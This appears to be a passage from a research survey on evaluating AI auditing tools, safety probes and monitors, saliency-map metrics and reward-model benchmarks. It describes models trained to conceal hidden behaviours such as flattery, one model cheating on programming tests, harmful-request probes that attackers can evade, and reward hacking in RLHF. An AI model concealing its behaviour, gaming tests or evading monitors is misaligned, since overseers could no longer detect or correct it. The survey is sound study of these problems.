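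The closest recent test of finding an unsuspected flaw is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and to avoid admitting it. An AI agent then investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with the help of one extra tool, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which generates many pieces of text for the model to continue. SAEs provided little benefit overall.

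This fits poorly with Nanda's account, because the agent was looking for something unknown. In one group of models, SAEs raised the detection of one behaviour, opposition to AI regulation, from 1 run in 16 to 8, but two tools that only prompt the model reached 15. In another case, the SAE's features pointed to competitive programming, but the agent did not follow up this useful clue and failed to work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues found that other tools also often did well in standalone tests without improving investigations. More capable agents may make better use of the clues.

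### Problems with trials

Trials take a lot of time and compute. AuditBench compared 13 set-ups on 56 models with 16 runs each, which makes 11,648 investigations. This was too slow for everyday design work, so the researchers developed their tools using a quicker proxy, which was whether the output contained useful evidence. Reward models are also judged by proxies, since few people can do a full RLHF run for every candidate. Anyone who can try only two or three tools needs some way to pick them, and a rank reversal can lead to a bad choice at that stage too.

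A trial can also be too narrow. Google DeepMind later built probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a probe averages its score over the whole prompt, a harmful passage of 50 tokens has little effect among 10,000 others. One of the team's solutions was to use the highest-scoring tokens instead. A trial with only short prompts could easily have favoured the wrong design. The work informed the probes that Google now uses in its Gemini models, although determined attackers can still get past them.

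A test designed to be hard may still be too easy. The 2025 DeepMind trial included harmless requests that sounded harmful, and the linear probe did almost perfectly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that similar probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of such requests in an independent set of prompts. In AuditBench, tools that use a model's internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with stronger training against confessing, the same tools did more than three percentage points worse than chat alone. Nobody knows which group future models will resemble, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

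For some harms, there are no suitable cases to test on. A detector of strategic deception needs examples of models that are definitely trying to create a false belief for some purpose. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have such examples. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just be following a reflex, and a model told to play a liar may just be following instructions. Training models to deceive deliberately would help, but it leaves the same doubt about what the model intends. A trial on any of these examples is a proxy, and somebody has to argue that it resembles the real danger. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their work uses probing as a proxy for the general usefulness of SAEs.

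The comparison should include using no tool, because a tool can make results worse. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately with uninformative explanations than with none. In AuditBench, a tool meant to make models more honest lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the models reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

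Combining tools may also work better than choosing one. Kramár and colleagues used a probe to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8% to a language model. This combination had a lower error rate than either tool alone, though with wide margins of uncertainty, and it cost far less than sending every case to the language model.

### Trying out the three monitors

If the company with three monitors can review false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, B looks best on its existing figures, whether or not attackers reword their messages. The company could check this on its own traffic by running all three monitors side by side for a few weeks, with the usual staff reviewing the alarms. It should also add to the trial an alternative that needs little computing power, such as a list of keywords or, if it has access to the assistant's internal activity, a linear probe.

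The company would also have to plant some bad messages, because it can't identify the ones in real traffic that every monitor missed. With about 570 reworded messages per monitor, it would have an 80% chance of confirming at the 95% level that B catches more than A (42% against 34%). To separate B from C (42% against 41%), it would need about 26,000 per monitor. It would be more sensible to treat B and C as tied on reworded messages and compare them on ordinary ones.

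If the company hired enough reviewers to handle false alarms on 5% of harmless messages, it should switch to A for ordinary messages. In the opening example, all of A's errors come from the 5% of harmless messages that look most suspicious. At a 5% false-alarm rate, A would therefore catch every bad message that attackers had not reworded, while B would still miss some.

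## Do metrics of explanation quality measure one thing?

The case for averaging metrics depends on each one being a noisy measure of the same quality. Saliency methods are a good way to test this, because researchers have scored the same methods on as many as 20 metrics.

### Three criteria

Researchers mostly judge saliency maps on three criteria. Faithfulness is how accurately a map reflects what the model relied on. Robustness is how little the map changes when the image changes slightly. Complexity is how much a reader has to take in, so a map that marks a few pixels scores better than one that marks hundreds.

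A map can do well on one criterion and badly on another. For example, the central blob that researchers use as a dummy map is perfectly robust but not faithful. If a model relies on many scattered details, a faithful map can't be simple.

Some studies also measure localisation, which is whether the map marks the object that people have outlined. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) warns that localisation metrics penalise a faithful map when the classifier relies on the object's surroundings, so it reports them separately from faithfulness.

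### Deletion and insertion

Faithfulness has several definitions, and two widely used metrics for it are deletion and insertion. Deletion removes parts of the image, starting with the most relevant according to the explanation, and averages the model's confidence after each removal, so a low score is good. Insertion starts with a blank image and adds the parts in the same order, so a high score is good.

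Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a photograph shows a dog. The photograph has four patches: head, body, legs and grass. The grass doesn't affect the classifier's confidence. Confidence is 50% with the head alone, 20% with the body alone (it could belong to many animals) and 10% with the legs alone. It is 90% with the head and body, 80% with the body and legs, and 50% with the head and legs. Map 1 ranks the patches from most to least important as head, body, legs, grass. Map 2 is the same except that it ranks the body above the head.

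| | Map 1 (head first) | Map 2 (body first) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence after each deletion | .8, .1, 0, 0 | .5, .1, 0, 0 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | .225 | .150 |
| Confidence after each insertion | .5, .9, .9, .9 | .2, .9, .9, .9 |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | .800 | .725 |

Map 2 scores better on deletion and map 1 scores better on insertion, and both calculations are correct. The head is the best single piece of evidence, but the body and legs can substitute for it, so removing the head has little effect on the model's output.

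Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, trace this kind of conflict to the unsettled question of whether a map should mark all the evidence or only a minimal set that is enough for the prediction. If a map marks only a minimal set, deleting that set leaves the duplicate evidence in place, so the model's confidence falls slowly. For this reason, they prefer to remove the least important parts first.

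Merging the two scores can hide the conflict. *Learn to Rank* (2026), for example, reports insertion minus deletion as a measure of faithfulness. Both maps of the dog get .575, so they appear tied.

As with other metrics that cover up pixels, the scores depend on what fills the covered area. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast scans, lists other choices that affect such tests, including the size of the removed parts and whether to track the predicted class or the correct one.

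### LATEC

The largest comparison of these metrics is probably LATEC, a 2024 benchmark by Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. It scores 17 saliency methods on 11 faithfulness metrics, 6 robustness metrics and 3 complexity metrics. It covers ordinary images, 3D volumes such as medical scans, and point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points in space. With three datasets and three networks for each data type, it examines 7,560 combinations.

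Klein and colleagues then asked whether the metrics agreed more than random rankings would. For a given dataset and network, each method gets 11 faithfulness ranks, one per metric. If the metrics ranked 17 methods at random, the standard deviation of those ranks would be about √((17² − 1)/12) = 4.9. They used Levene's test, which compares spreads, to check whether the real ranks were significantly closer together. Their significance threshold was 10%, so random ranks would pass about one time in ten.

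For images, a method's ranks were significantly closer than random in 51% of cases on average across all 17 methods, but this figure varied widely. It was highest for Kernel SHAP (89%), DeepLIFT SHAP (80%) and Expected Gradients (77%), a relative of Integrated Gradients that uses many comparison images instead of one. It was only about 27% for gradient-times-input, DeepLIFT, ScoreCAM and Occlusion, which covers parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes.

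Even the 27% figure is inflated by the complexity metrics, on which every method passed every time. On faithfulness alone, Occlusion passed for none of the nine combinations of dataset and network, and ScoreCAM passed for one. With only eleven ranks, failing the test doesn't prove that the metrics are no better than random. But a researcher who used only one or two of them could have placed Occlusion almost anywhere, since its faithfulness ranks in the pooled image results run from 2nd to 16th.

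Klein and colleagues propose an "aggregate-then-rank" scheme. For each metric, they take a method's median score on every dataset and network, average the medians and rank the methods. They then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks, separately for each criterion. This is the average-rank rule with a measure of disagreement added. The standard deviation is useful for a case like LRP Attention, a method for transformer networks. Its mean faithfulness rank on images is a respectable 7.5, but the standard deviation is 6.0, more than random ranks would give, because it came first on three metrics and 16th or 17th on three others.

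Expected Gradients was the top method overall, and Klein and colleagues recommend trying it first. On images, it ranked first for robustness and second for faithfulness, behind DeepLIFT SHAP, but last on all three complexity metrics. On point clouds, it ranked about eighth of 14 for both faithfulness and robustness, so its ranking depends a good deal on the data.

### How many qualities?

If the three criteria reflected one quality, methods that did well on one would tend to do well on the others. In LATEC's published average ranks for images, Spearman's rho is .41 between faithfulness and robustness, .15 between faithfulness and complexity, and −.34 between robustness and complexity. With only 17 methods, any of these correlations could differ from zero by chance, but none is close to what a single quality would produce.

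The metrics within a criterion should agree better. Yet the average rho between two of the 11 faithfulness metrics is only .22 on images. This alone doesn't defeat averaging. If k metrics are equally noisy readings of one quality, with an average correlation of r, the reliability of their average is

kr/(1 + (k − 1)r).

The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing estimates the reliability of several measures combined. For 11 metrics with a correlation of .22, it gives about .75, far higher than the reliability of any one metric.

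However, the faithfulness metrics do not look like equally noisy measures of one thing. Insertion and deletion rank the methods similarly on images (.81), despite the conflict in the dog example. Two other metrics rank them in nearly opposite orders (−.74): ROAD, which removes pixels and fills the gaps with noisy estimates, and sufficiency, which here means whether images with similar maps get the same prediction. LRP Attention is first on ROAD and last on sufficiency. LRP, an older method that passes relevance back through the network layer by layer, is 16th on ROAD and first on sufficiency. Two unrelated rankings of 17 methods would be this strongly opposed less than once in a thousand times, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even with 55 possible pairs of faithfulness metrics.

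The robustness metrics seem to measure at least two qualities. Two of them measure how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, and their rankings correlate at a rho of .94. Three others measure "relative stability", which compares the change in the map with the change in the input, the output or the network's internal activity. Their rankings correlate with each other at rhos above .99, but the correlation between the two groups is close to zero. A plain average of the six robustness metrics gives relative stability half the weight, and Expected Gradients ranks first on all three relative stability metrics. If those three are counted as one metric, Expected Gradients still leads on robustness for images, but its lead in average rank shrinks from 1.3 places to 0.6.

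Metrics can agree because they share a fault. The three complexity metrics agree almost perfectly on images, but Klein and colleagues trust them least. All three treat each pixel independently, so a map with a few scattered pixels counts as simpler than one with a single compact patch. They therefore ranked methods whose maps looked tidy and localised among the most complex.

### When the network or the data changes

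Meta-Rank, another 2024 benchmark, covers a narrower set of metrics in more varied settings. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2024) tested eight saliency methods with six networks, four image datasets and two removal orders (most relevant first and least relevant first). They ran 26 of the possible combinations and counted two rankings as strongly correlated if their rho was above .8.

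The methods' rankings correlated strongly in only 2 of 18 comparisons when the network changed, 5 of 18 when the dataset changed, and none of 9 when the removal order changed. ROAD was designed to make the two removal orders agree, but it produced no strong correlations in the four settings where Duan and colleagues tried it. A rho of .8 is a demanding standard for eight methods, and many of the weaker correlations may have been moderate, so these figures don't mean that the rankings usually reverse.

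By contrast, the rankings barely changed during a single training run. Duan and colleagues saved several versions of a network as it learned to classify aerial photographs. The rankings after 100 and 150 passes through the data each differed from the ranking after 200 by one change. Random measurement error therefore probably does not explain the differences between networks and datasets.

Klein and colleagues partly disagree. They found that rankings usually carried over between datasets and networks within one kind of data, but not from images to volumes or point clouds. The rankings may have carried over partly because LATEC includes some methods that do badly almost everywhere on images, which makes any two rankings look more alike.

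Duan and colleagues also combined their 26 rankings. For each pair of methods, they found the share p of settings in which one beat the other, converted it to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and solved for scores whose differences matched those values. Gradient-times-input came first with 2.32, followed by Integrated Gradients with 2.07 and DeepLIFT with 1.08. The first two were close, since a gap of .25 implies that gradient-times-input would win in about 56% of settings.

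Meta-Rank's combined ranking offers some of the best support for aggregation. Six methods appear in both Meta-Rank and LATEC, and LATEC's average faithfulness ranks for images put the same three at the top, again with gradient-times-input first. The rank correlation (rho) across all six is .77. The two teams used different networks and partly different metrics but reached a similar overall order, even though rankings from single settings were unstable. However, LATEC's averages are close together, at 7.1 for gradient-times-input and 7.6 for Guided Backprop, which ranked last of the six in Meta-Rank.

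### Newer benchmarks

Two studies from autumn 2026 found better agreement than LATEC did. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on 17 metrics, using models that read documents. Several faithfulness metrics agreed moderately or strongly, but monotonicity and infidelity did not agree with the others, and the researchers judged both unreliable. Infidelity checks whether an explanation correctly predicts how the output changes when the input does.

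Part of the improvement may come from the set-up. Saifullah and colleagues scored every method on the same units, whole words and image patches, so methods that mark single pixels were no longer compared with methods that mark large areas. They also checked which replacement values harmed the model's performance when substituted for parts of the document. Their best method overall was Occlusion, the one on which LATEC's faithfulness metrics never agreed significantly.

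*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) turns each explanation into a predictor and tests it on new data. It ranked four explanation methods in 1,040 combinations of dataset, model and data split. On average, its rankings had a rho of .45 with those from an older metric called faithfulness correlation, and .43 with those from infidelity. Metrics built so differently would be unlikely to agree even this much if "faithfulness" didn't refer to anything real. However, infidelity did about as well as faithfulness correlation, which most people would consider safer, so the two studies give different impressions of infidelity.

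Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, explain why agreement may be misleading. Many metrics alter the input and measure how the output changes, which is also how many explanation methods work. Such a metric may favour a method because the two share assumptions. Occlusion works by removing parts of the input, so its first place is a reason for caution.

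Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for a metric. Its score should depend on the case being explained and on the model, but not on how the model behaves with unrealistic inputs. Their metric, AXE, works on tables of data such as loan applications. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, say income and age, and uses only those to find the real applicants most similar to the one whose decision is being explained. If the model gave them the same decision, the explanation gets a good score.

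One test of AXE used ten models rigged to secretly base every decision on a protected feature, such as race or sex. Each model behaved differently on unrealistic inputs, which caused one of two popular explanation methods, LIME or SHAP, to attribute its decisions to a harmless feature. A sound metric should give a better score to an explanation that names the protected feature. AXE did so for all ten models. A metric that alters the most important features did so for seven, and one that alters the least important features did so for three. On six of the ten models, one of these last two metrics succeeded and the other failed.

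The test suits AXE because each model used a single feature and each explanation promoted a single feature. AXE measures which features predict the model's decisions, and these may not be the features the model uses. If postcode closely tracks race in the data, an explanation that names postcode could score almost as well as one that names race, even if the model never uses postcode. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), Rawal, Delaney and colleagues extend the argument to choosing between models that make similar predictions for different reasons. AXE is useful, but it adds another definition of a good explanation.

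### Usefulness to people

None of these metrics measures whether an explanation helps anyone. Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, tested this with 62 people and three saliency methods. Participants saw a face masked to show only the pixels a saliency map ranked highest, in ten steps from 5% to 60% of the image. At each step they chose "happy", "angry" or "I don't know". The researchers also gave the masked images to the classifier and used its performance as the automatic metric.

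People did best with Guided Backprop, then LRP, then the plain gradient. No method was clearly best on the automatic metric, and the plain gradient scored highest at some mask sizes. Biessmann and Refiano concluded that automatic metrics don't rank methods consistently or show what is useful to people. That conclusion is broad, given that they tested only one kind of automatic metric at ten mask sizes.

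The classifier was also poor. A longer account, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2019), reports results on 114 faces that amount to an accuracy of about 59%, below the 61% that always answering "happy" would have achieved. An automatic metric that relies on such a classifier has little chance of telling good maps from bad ones.

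The human ranking also needs careful interpretation, because the experiment may have measured how well each map draws a face. The 2018 sanity checks showed that Guided Backprop's maps look much like the output of an edge detector. People can recognise a smile from its outline, whatever the classifier used. A measure of how well a map draws a face is useful to someone labelling faces, but not to someone checking the classifier.

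Many people who use explanations don't rely on metrics. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. These conflicts are between explanations rather than metrics, but they lead to the same choice of which tool to believe.

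In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants saw a conflict, they chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option, and gradient-times-input 7%. Common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), or that its explanation matched their intuition (32%). Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed a metric such as fidelity. The sample is small and several years old, but it suggests that when people don't use a flawed metric, they usually rely on habit instead.

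### What this means for the four views

A ranking pooled across metrics is probably informative within one criterion and one kind of data, as the similar results of LATEC and Meta-Rank suggest. Averaging faithfulness, robustness and complexity has much weaker support, because the three don't appear to reflect one quality. Near-duplicates such as the relative stability metrics should count as one metric. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends reporting the disagreements between metrics, which would have shown LRP Attention's uneven record.

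Veto rules work badly when every metric is a required test. On images, no method in LATEC ranks in the top half on all 11 faithfulness metrics, so requiring this would exclude all 17 methods. Requiring a good rank on ROAD alone would exclude LRP, and requiring one on sufficiency alone would exclude LRP Attention. This is another reason to keep the list of vetoes short.

People who favour meta-evaluation can cite the complexity metrics as a good reason not to use agreement as a test of validity. But better testing can't settle what faithfulness should mean. Shanklin and colleagues break a faithfulness metric into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results.

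People who judge tools by their task can make some of these choices. An engineer who suspects that an X-ray classifier relies on a hospital tag wants to know whether the prediction changes without the tag, so deletion is a closer test than insertion. Insertion is closer if the engineer wants to know whether the tag alone is enough to trigger the diagnosis.

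## Do benchmark scores predict how a reward model performs in training?

Most developers can't do a full RLHF run with every candidate reward model, so they usually choose one by its benchmark score, a proxy for the result of training. Benchmark scores have predicted best-of-N results well on some tasks but have often failed to predict which of several good reward models will work best in RLHF.

### Accuracy and the two uses

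Most benchmarks measure pairwise accuracy. Each test item has a prompt and two answers, and people or an automatic check has marked one answer as better. The reward model scores each answer separately. Its pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

Best-of-N uses a reward model or a judge only to choose among finished answers. The language model does not change, and only the order of the scores matters.

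RLHF does change the language model, which researchers call the policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the rest less likely. The policy writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. The algorithm tries to maximise

average score − λ × KL,

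where KL measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point and λ sets the penalty for moving. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used algorithm of this kind.

RLHF is a harder test of a reward model than best-of-N. Best-of-16 can only pick from 16 answers sampled from the original model. RLHF can push the policy towards answers it almost never wrote before, including bad ones that the reward model scores too highly, a problem called reward hacking.

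Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, ran an early test of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data after flipping different shares of the preference labels. Each model in turn served as the ground truth, with the other nine as imperfect copies. Accuracy correlated with the results, with a Spearman's rho of .75 for best-of-N and .61 for PPO, though reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. Because the ten models differed mainly in how many labels were wrong, accuracy is probably a weaker predictor for reward models that differ in design and training data.

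### A test with human voters

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used real reward models and real people. They chose nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, the predecessor of *RewardBench 2*. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers paired the answer each reward model ranked highest with another of the 16. They then trained a separate copy of the policy on each reward model's pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of comparisons instead of scoring new answers during training.

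The trained models spent six days on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, and the comparison drew 12,190 votes. The original policy scored 1178. Five of the nine trained models scored higher, up to 1216. The other four scored between 1172 and 1176, which is within the margin of error of about ten points, even though their reward models were also well regarded.

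RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the voters' scores, but this doesn't mean that reward models with lower RewardBench scores are generally better. All nine reward models were near the top of that benchmark, and a correlation within such a narrow group can differ greatly from the one across all reward models. Some developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. *RewardBench 2* suggests this because scores on the old and new versions agreed less for other people's reward models than for the paper's own.

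Frick and colleagues also built their own benchmark, PPE, which includes 16,038 earlier Chatbot Arena votes on answers from 20 language models. Pairwise accuracy on these votes was the best predictor of success in training. A reward model's accuracy in ranking the 20 language models overall had almost no correlation with success.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B was the best of the nine reward models at ranking the 20 language models (rho = .95) but the worst on individual pairs (57%), and the policy trained with it did no better than the original policy. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was the worst at ranking language models (rho = .69), yet the policy trained with it came fourth of nine. Training depends on comparing answers to the same prompt, so the difference between ranking models and judging pairs resembles the one in machine translation between judging whole systems and judging single sentences.

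Pairwise accuracy has its own weakness, since it can reward a model for favouring length. Frick and colleagues included a dummy reward model that favours longer answers, and it agreed with the voters on 59.8% of pairs, beating three of the nine real reward models, including OffsetBias. When voters had preferred the shorter answer, the dummy agreed only 6% of the time. On a separate set of pairs, where one answer was objectively correct, it scored 46%, which is worse than guessing.

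The voters who judged the trained models may well have shared this preference for length. When the researchers adjusted the voters' scores for style, accuracy on the earlier votes predicted them slightly less well, while accuracy on the objective pairs predicted them as well as before. Popularity is also an imperfect measure of quality, as OpenAI found after adding a reward signal based on user feedback to GPT-4o.

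### The average or the weakest domain?

Frick and colleagues also examined how best to combine a reward model's scores across kinds of prompt, which is relevant to the dispute between averages and vetoes. They used six categories of votes: hard prompts, easy prompts, instruction following, coding, maths, and pairs of similar answers. After putting the categories on a common scale, they summarised each reward model by its lowest category score, its highest, or a value in between.

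For nearly every metric, the summary statistics closest to the lowest score best predicted the voters' verdict. With pairwise accuracy, the correlation peaked at .80 near the bottom of the range. The published tables give a similar result without rescaling, since the plain average of the six accuracies correlates with the voters' scores at about .71 and the lowest of the six at about .79.

Frick and colleagues suggest that the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain during training, so strength in other domains doesn't make up for it. This favours the lowest-score rule over the average. The main objection to that rule is that .60 may be good on one metric and useless on another, but this applies less here because all six numbers are accuracies on the same kind of task. The result doesn't show where to set a minimum score, so it supports a veto only indirectly.

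The evidence is also thin. With nine reward models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of .79 runs from about .3 to .95, so the true advantage over the average could be zero. The pattern appears in several metrics, but that adds little evidence because all of them rely on the same nine trained policies. If exploitation explains the pattern, it should be stronger in PPO, where the policy keeps producing new answers, than in DPO. Frick and colleagues did not test PPO, and they warn that it may need different qualities in a reward model.

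### Accurate scores that barely differ

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart a reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be worse for training than an inaccurate one.

Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time. The hypothetical reward models below score those answers.

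| Answer | True quality | Score from P | Score from Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | .52 | .80 |
| Middling | .5 | .50 | .90 |
| Poor | 0 | .48 | .10 |

P orders all three pairs correctly. Q scores the middling answer above the good one, so it gets one pair wrong and its accuracy is 67%. The average quality of the policy's answers starts at 0.5.

A simplified training step multiplies each answer's probability by e^(score − average score), then rescales the results to add up to 100%. With P, whose average score is .50, the good answer rises only from 33.3% to 34.0%, the poor one falls to 32.7%, and average quality reaches .507. With Q, whose average score is .60, the good answer rises to 38.4%, the middling one rises to 42.5%, and the poor one falls to 19.1%. Average quality reaches .597, so Q produces more than 14 times as much improvement as P in one step.

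The ranking reverses if the reward model is used for best-of-N, or if training goes on long enough with no penalty for moving away from the starting policy. When the system generates four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, average quality is .90 with P and .59 with Q. In long training without the penalty, the policy trained with Q ends up giving the middling answer every time, which brings average quality back down to .5, while the policy trained with P slowly shifts to the good answer.

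Razin and colleagues measure the spread of scores by reward variance, the average squared difference between an answer's score and the policy's average score. The variance is about .0003 for P and .127 for Q. They prove that, all else being equal, the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer.

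Multiplying P's scores by 20 would easily fix it, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on the same overall scale before comparing them. But a reward model can use the whole scale and still give nearly equal scores to the answers a particular policy tends to write, so it can have high variance with one policy and low variance with another.

To test the theory, the researchers needed to know the true quality of every answer, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. They trained five ordinary reward models on its labels and made a perfectly accurate one by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. On the policy's own answers, the ordinary reward models were only 59% to 66% accurate, but their scores had variances of .31 to .63, compared with .11 for the perfectly accurate model.

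The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones did. Even ArmoRM, which defined true quality, was less effective than one of the ordinary reward models during the first couple of passes through the data. After one pass, the true improvement correlated at .83 with reward variance and at −.51 with accuracy on a standard set of answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, .94. This modestly supports combining metrics that capture different qualities.

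These correlations cover only six reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow. The negative correlation for accuracy is therefore not typical, as they acknowledge. They also found that with an ordinary reward model, true quality levelled off sooner and could fall if training continued.

High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy but was too inaccurate to give the best results. The best reward model also changed from one policy to another, so a leaderboard that gives each reward model a single score can't identify the best one for each policy.

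### Strong prediction for best-of-N, weak for PPO

*RewardBench 2* tests both uses on a larger scale. Most of its items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. The researchers ran best-of-16 with 113 reward models on seven tasks, including maths, coding and factual questions. Benchmark scores correlated at .87 with the results.

That success may not carry over to more subjective tasks. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which both answers are generally good but only one meets a particular user's needs. Scores on the benchmark correlated with best-of-16 results at a rho of .26 and with PPO results at .37. Ma and colleagues emphasise that this beats two earlier benchmarks for personal preferences, which reached .14 at best. But they compared only six reward models, and a rho based on six models has to reach about .89 to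 be significant at the 5% level. Their policy was also very small, at half a billion parameters. This evidence falls well short of supporting their claim that the benchmark is a faithful predictor.

*RewardBench 2* used PPO to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows four of the 17 reward models. The best-of-16 results come from a different set of tasks, so they are not comparable with the PPO results.

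| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Built on a Tulu model, best benchmark score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Built on a Tulu model, average benchmark score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Built on a Tulu model, with flipped training labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The Llama-based reward model ranked first of the 17 on both the benchmark and best-of-16, but barely improved the policy in PPO. The third reward model in the table scored 23 points lower on the benchmark but raised the policy by six points, so the two models' benchmark ranking was reversed in training.

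The researchers attribute this mainly to lineage. A reward model is usually trained from a language model, and PPO worked much better when that model came from the same lineage as the policy. Two lineages can differ only in their later training, as with Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which both descend from Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts also mattered, since two Tulu-based reward models trained on a different set of prompts raised the policy to only 57.0 and 58.5.

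Nine reasonably good reward models matched the policy in both respects. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The researchers reported the best result from several training settings for each reward model, so differences this small may be due to chance. The benchmark did identify the bad reward models. The three trained on flipped labels scored 42 or less, and their policies scored between 38.0 and 56.4.

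The correlation between benchmark and PPO results therefore depends on which reward models are included. It is about +.72 across all 17, but about −.72 without the three bad ones. The negative figure is partly a product of the design, since five of the remaining 14 were deliberate mismatches and most of these had high benchmark scores. But a developer with a shortlist is in much the same position, because the bad reward models are already gone and the best public ones may be mismatched. *RewardBench 2* recommends applying the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own policy instead of using the finished reward model.

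It isn't clear how general the lineage effect is. In the experiment by Frick and colleagues, a reward model from the InternLM family came third with a Llama policy, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B itself gave no improvement. They used DPO, which uses the reward model's choice of answers but not the size of its scores, so the effect may be weaker with DPO. That may also be why accuracy predicted success fairly well.

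### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of these models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks. They used each to train a copy of Qwen3-8B under the same conditions. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The copy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of maths, science, coding and general instructions, but the copy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

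Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the written reasoning. In one of their examples, a user says that a presentation went terribly. The better answer is sympathetic and also contains a bulleted list, while the worse one is cold. A reward model that picks the sympathetic answer because of its bullet points chooses correctly, but a policy trained with it may learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

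Another model, Gemini-3-Pro, wrote reference reasons for each verdict, and the reward model's reasons were checked against them. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for which the reasons did not match.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Wrong reasons, RRM-32B | Wrong reasons, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| *RewardBench 2* | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
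| PPE, human votes | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

Lai and colleagues then counted a verdict as correct only if the reasons were right too. On HelpSteer3, this lowered RRM-32B's score to 30.6% and Qwen3-14B's to 44.5%. Across the reward models they tried, the stricter score correlated at .92 to .96 with the trained policies' performance, compared with .22 to .38 for ordinary accuracy.

Much of the contrast comes from the collapsed run. The correlations appear to cover seven reward models. Without RRM-32B, the published figures for the other six give correlations of .65 to .81 for ordinary accuracy and .81 to .92 for the stricter score. The stricter score still does better, but the gap is much smaller. A metric that predicts a collapse is valuable, but a single collapse is limited evidence that the stricter score can do so.

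The collapse has other possible explanations. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the policy, so the lineage effect may have helped it. Written reasons also may not be the real cause of a verdict, a faithfulness problem that also affects saliency maps. Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference reasons and did the checking, so it may have marked down sound reasons that differed from its own, although Lai and colleagues did check its judgments against human annotators.

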